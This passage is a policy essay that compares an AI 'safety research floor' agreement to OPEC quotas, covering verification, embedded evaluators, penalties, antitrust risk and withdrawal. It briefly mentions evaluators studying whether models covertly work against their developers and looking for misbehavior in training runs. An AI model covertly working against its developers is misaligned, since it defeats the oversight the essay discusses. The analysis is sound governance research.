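The change would be too small to notice. Suppose a developer cuts safety's share of its research labor from 20 to 15 percent, which raises the share for capabilities from 80 to 85. If the pace of progress varies with the square root of that labor, as Gan assumed for computing power, its models improve about 3 percent faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently tried to measure a change about 30 times as large, with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates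 that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The uncertainty in that estimate is much larger than 3 percent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 percent range as 1.5 to 2.8, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks.

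The parties would therefore have to inspect the research itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one proposal, compute accounting, which starts with a registry of what a data center's chips are doing. Inspectors check the registry, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips running for 720 hours in a month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. An operator that can account for 7 million of them has at most 200,000, or less than 3 percent, left for secret work.

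This suits a ban on large training runs, where inspectors only need to know that a forbidden run wouldn't fit. Under a floor, they also need to know what the declared hours were used for. The same paper suggests limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could still answer text requests but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. This limit separates training from everyday use, but research agents also work largely by answering requests. An agent writing a safety test and an agent writing code for the next model would probably look much the same.

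*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a computing cluster, even if the two sides trust none of the same processors. The records would be raw evidence of how a developer used its computers. The paper doesn't cover how to judge whether the declared work complies with an agreement, or how to find undeclared computers. Undeclared computers could put a developer below a floor on safety research by adding to its total. A developer that declares 100 units of research, 20 of them for safety, appears to comply with a 20 percent floor. If it also has 25 undeclared units working on capabilities, its true share is 16 percent.

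An inspector would still have to look at what the agents were doing, but a sample would be enough. If the inspector picks 1,000 tasks at random, weighted by the labor each one used, and finds that 15 percent are safety research, the true share is very probably between 13 and 17 percent, which is below the 20 percent floor. Getting access and agreeing on which tasks count are harder than the statistics.

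### What evaluators can see

Anthropic has given METR the kind of access such a sample would need. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Research on architecture is probably mostly capabilities work, so METR could count it as such without reading it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

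OpenAI's arrangements would be much less useful for checking a floor. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, which TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes as short pilots:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
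- Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A fall in its safety share could easily go unnoticed.

Trade secrets limit what evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's acceleration. In a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. A safety floor would require less disclosure, because a single percentage doesn't tell a rival how to build a better model. But if a project were disputed, the developer might have to describe it in detail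 to prove that it was safety research.

A floor would also have to be measured the same way at every company. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that people in the negotiations discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but separate teams might classify the same kind of project differently. OPEC partly avoids that problem by using one set of outside sources for all its members.

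The companies also choose their evaluators, much as OPEC+ ministers choose whose production estimates to use. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. An evaluator that could lose other business with the company may hesitate to report a breach.

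Inspection can be slow, too. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published a week later. If inspectors took that long after each quarter ended, a breach that began on January 1 would become public in late June. Evaluators based permanently at the company should be able to reveal a breach sooner.

Employees might reveal a breach sooner, as they did with OpenAI's Superalignment pledge. But OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

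Asking employees to estimate their own work is a poor substitute for inspection. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In informal polls that October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast. (Individual productivity and company-wide progress are different things, but the gap is still a warning about self-reported figures.)

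### Matching the cheat

In a price war, other exporters lower the cheat's revenue. The nearest equivalent under a safety floor would be for rivals to cut their own safety work. That would remove the cheat's advantage in the race but make a disaster more likely for everyone.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three developers adds roughly 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a shared catastrophe if it complies with the floor, and 3 points if it doesn't. The total is 6 percent when all comply and 7 percent when one cheats. If the other two retaliate by also abandoning the floor, it rises to 9 percent. Their retaliation endangers them as much as it endangers the cheat. In a price war, by contrast, a large exporter with low costs can hope to outlast the cheat.

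A developer's threat to answer a breach by cutting its own safety work is nevertheless easier to believe than Saudi Arabia's threat of a price war. Saudi Arabia loses money when it floods the market, while a developer that cuts safety work regains lost ground and may be tempted to make the cuts anyway. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice.

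Whether such a threat deters developers depends on how seriously they take the shared risk. A developer that thinks the danger is small has little to fear except losing its lead, which it keeps until its rivals discover the breach. Retaliation might also be hard to stop, because each developer would want proof that the others had restored their safety work before restoring its own. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that retaliated were more likely to break up, although retaliation may have been a symptom of existing trouble.

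### Penalties that don't add to the danger

A better penalty would make the cheating developer lose money or time without making anyone's AI less safe. Other developers could begin by withholding shared research from it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists several ways developers might cooperate, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods and pooling computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have already done a little of this, running a joint test of publicly released models in 2025.

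Excluding a cheating developer from everything members share would cut off the one that most needed help with safety. Members could keep sending it accident reports but deny it the pooled computing power. However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives supporting smaller labs as one reason for pooling. A large developer with its own data centers would hardly notice losing access.

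Customers and job applicants might punish a developer once a breach became public. Amodei writes that companies almost always become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and it concerns admired practices rather than broken promises. Customers who mainly want the most capable model might even prefer the cheating developer's model.

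Losing access to chips would hurt far more. Most developers buy or rent their chips, so cutting one off would require help from chipmakers, cloud companies or a government. Companies that jointly refused to supply a competitor could be breaking competition law. The threat would also be weaker in an agreement between the United States and China, because the United States already restricts chip exports to China. Amodei wants it to keep doing so while seeking cooperation on safety. The United States can't take away chips it already withholds, although it could offer them as a reward.

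Legal penalties look most promising, but they might have to be larger than most companies could pay in the middle of a race. In Gan's racing model, a competitor that cheated alone raised its chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that gain would be worth $22 billion. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $44 billion to deter cheating.

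A delay may be more practical. The cheat in Gan's model finished about 1.3 months early, so holding back its next AI model for six weeks would roughly cancel the gain. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the law Amodei proposes would let regulators block commercial releases, and also internal training or use, if they found the risks unacceptable. Amodei doesn't propose this power as a penalty for doing too little safety research, but it could be used as one. It would have to cover internal use, or the cheat could use the new model for research during the delay.

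Without a law, developers that agreed on penalties might be taken to court. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that US courts may treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is normally illegal whatever its purpose. A developer that slows down on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement. The risk grows once developers add verification, duties to notify one another and penalties for breaking the deal, since these help to prove that an agreement exists. They could face years of litigation and triple damages.

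Courts might not accept safety as a defense. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Courts might view a floor somewhat more favorably than a pause, because a floor restricts how developers divide their labor and doesn't stop them from releasing products, but no court has considered a floor. A 1980s-style exemption for joint research might not help either, because the existing US statute protects qualifying research ventures from being automatically ruled illegal but excludes agreements that restrict output.

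Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out four ways to make developers stop work on models that fail dangerous-capability tests: public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor more defensible than a direct agreement, but thinks only a legal duty would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. AI legislation has mostly stalled in the United States. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), that could change after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

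A law could still be easy to evade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. A numerical floor on safety research is harder to satisfy with careful wording, but only if someone outside the company decides what counts.

### Could one developer make up the difference?

For several years, Saudi Arabia responded to others' overproduction by producing less itself. A swing developer would similarly do extra safety work whenever others did too little. If five developers each have 100 units of research labor and must spend at least 20 percent of it on safety, together they should provide at least 100 units of safety work. If one provides only 10, a swing developer can provide 30 to keep the total at 100.

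A swing developer would need labor that it could move. It may be better placed than an oil exporter, which has to keep expensive wells idle. By November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, and it was moving more than 100 others. AI agents should be even easier to reassign. But a swing developer can give up only as much capabilities work as it does. If each of the other four developers provided only 10 units, it would have to provide 60, and if they provided none, it would have to provide all 100 of its units.

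By doing more safety work, the swing developer risks losing its place in the race. Under the same square-root assumption, a developer that moves from 20 to 30 units of safety work slows down by about 6 percent and loses a little over three weeks in a year. At 60 units it would lose about three and a half months. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Amodei, so a year at that level could erase the swing developer's lead. Saudi Arabia also gave up market share, but it still profited from every barrel it sold, whereas safety research brings in little revenue.

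Savings would help a developer hold out. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its record-breaking share sale should have given it plenty of cash. But it now also has shareholders who can sell if it falls behind. The shares briefly dropped below their initial price of $83 before the end of that month, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

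A developer's willingness to hold back is harder to judge. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says no safety incident prompted the delay. This shows that a leading developer will accept some delay on its own. But the delay wasn't meant to make up for a rival's shortfall, and six weeks is much shorter than the years Saudi Arabia held back. Amodei also argues that a company has more influence over others' safety practices when it leads. If he is right, a swing developer that fell behind would lose some of the influence that made its restraint useful.

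The biggest difference is that safety work is less interchangeable than barrels of oil. If a developer publishes a safety method that its rivals can adopt, everyone may benefit, but monitoring its own agents mainly protects its own systems. If only half of a swing developer's extra work is useful elsewhere, it must do 20 extra units to replace the 10 that a rival has dropped. The rival also has to put the results to use, which a careless developer may not do.

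Making up the difference would also reward the cheat, as it did in oil, because a developer that could count on others' published safety research would have less reason to pay for its own. A swing developer could perhaps fill a temporary gap, such as one caused by a rival's financial trouble, but regularly making up for cheating looks even less attractive than it was for Saudi Arabia.

### Does a lead last?

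An exporter that keeps to its quota still owns the oil it left in the ground, but a developer can't save unused computing power for later. And if AI is speeding up AI research, a small lead might grow until no rival can close it.

METR's assessment is some of the best evidence that research gains are compounding. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, tentatively about 80 percent, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own policy calls dramatic acceleration. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her and adds that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

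There are good reasons for doubt. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Many of the tests have clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, and other factors probably explained more of the acceleration in late 2025 than AI did. The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is fairly strong, but the evidence that the process will keep reinforcing itself is much weaker.

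Even compounding progress wouldn't automatically make a lead permanent. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one a month behind the other, and AI doubles the speed of research every year. The follower stays a month behind, but the leader makes more progress in that month as research speeds up. Measured at today's pace, the lead equals about one month of progress now, two months in a year and four months in two years. The lead could become unrecoverable if the leader used it to win most of the customers, or if a month's difference were enough to decide the race.

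That possibility weakens any threat of future punishment. In the model of five oil producers, the threat works despite a detection lag of three and a half years only because the competition never ends. If, for illustration, the AI race had a 40 percent chance of ending each year, the same calculation would allow a lag of only about eight months. This still understates the problem, because a breach could help the cheat win when the race ended.

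A rule about how developers use new models might leave more time to detect and answer a breach. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. If new models keep arriving every month or two, a 90-day wait would usually leave researchers working with a model at least one generation old. This would slow a cheat's efforts to extend a small lead much more than a 14-day wait would.

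### Repaying with a growing workforce

OPEC+ measures a member's overproduction debt in barrels. A similar rule for AI would let developers shrink their debts, relative to their size, by growing. Suppose a developer has 30,000 research agents, about as many as Anthropic reportedly runs, and must assign 20 percent of them to safety. If it assigns only 15 percent for three months, it is 1,500 agents short each month and owes 4,500 agent-months of safety work.

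By the time the developer makes up the safety work it withheld, it has 120,000 agents. It can make up the shortfall in three months by assigning an extra 1,500 agents to safety, which is 1.25 percent of its labor, compared with the 5 percent it originally withheld. If the agreement measures the shortfall as a share of labor instead, the developer has to assign an extra 5 percent, or 6,000 agents, for three months.

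| Agents at the time of repayment | Extra share of labor if the debt is 4,500 agent-months | Agent-months owed if the debt is 5% of labor for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5% | 4,500 |
| 60,000 | 2.5% | 9,000 |
| 120,000 | 1.25% | 18,000 |

A debt measured in agent-months gives a growing developer a strong reason to delay repayment. A debt measured in shares of labor is the better rule because it removes that advantage. Demanding 18,000 agent-months for a shortfall of 4,500 would take the same fraction of the developer's research as it originally owed, so the demand is less harsh than it may seem. Later agents may also be more capable, so an agent-month wouldn't be a stable unit. An agreement would still need monthly installments, or a developer could leave most of the repayment until the end, as Kazakhstan did.

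Safety research done late, on a newer model, may be more informative than the work a developer skipped. Amodei makes a similar point about 2023, arguing that slowing down then would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of AI agents.

But it can't protect people from a model the developer has already released, or stop that model from helping to build its successor. In a passage Felstead quotes, Anthropic has warned that rare faults in today's models could compound as those models build later ones. Three months of missed tests might therefore do harm that later testing would not undo.

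Requiring a developer to make up missed work before its next model would make more sense than setting a date. The developer could be forbidden to start its next large training run until the work was done. Amodei's proposed law includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and Anthropic says it will extend its own training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. The amount of research owed is easier to measure than whether safeguards are satisfactory. However, a developer could meet the requirement with hurried or unhelpful research, so someone would have to review its quality too.

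### Leaving the agreement

The UAE left OPEC instead of cheating on a larger scale, and a developer might likewise prefer leaving an agreement to cheating on it. No published proposal for a safety floor seems to explain how a member could leave. A dissatisfied developer that can't leave has more reason to cheat in secret, but if members can leave overnight, they have little reason to rely on each other's promises.

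A notice period is an obvious compromise. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* mentions as a possible model for AI agreements, requires a state to give three months' notice and explain its reasons before withdrawing. An AI agreement could require a departing developer to keep to the floor and admit inspectors for the same period. Its rivals would then have three months' warning, whereas they might learn of secret cheating only months afterwards. The developer should also have to settle any debt before it leaves, because otherwise leaving would be the easiest way to cancel one.

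A three-month notice period is long when the leading developers are only a few months apart. A developer that expected to lose the race would be tempted to start cheating as soon as it gave notice, so inspectors would need to watch it most closely during that period. A shorter period would reduce the temptation but give the other developers less time to respond.

Members would probably also want protection against outsiders. For example, the floor could fall from 20 to 10 percent if an outsider's best model came within two months of theirs. This would be safer than letting everyone leave, because members would keep the inspections and half of the required safety work. Someone independent would have to measure the gap, since members that wanted a lower floor would have reason to exaggerate the threat.

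The remaining members might insist on being released from the agreement if a large developer left. This would discourage departures, because a developer that left could no longer count on the others' restraint, but it would also allow a single departure to end the agreement. A floor set by law would avoid this risk within one country, much as the Texas Railroad Commission's quotas bound every producer in the state. But a government that joined an international floor could still withdraw, which would free every developer under its authority at once.
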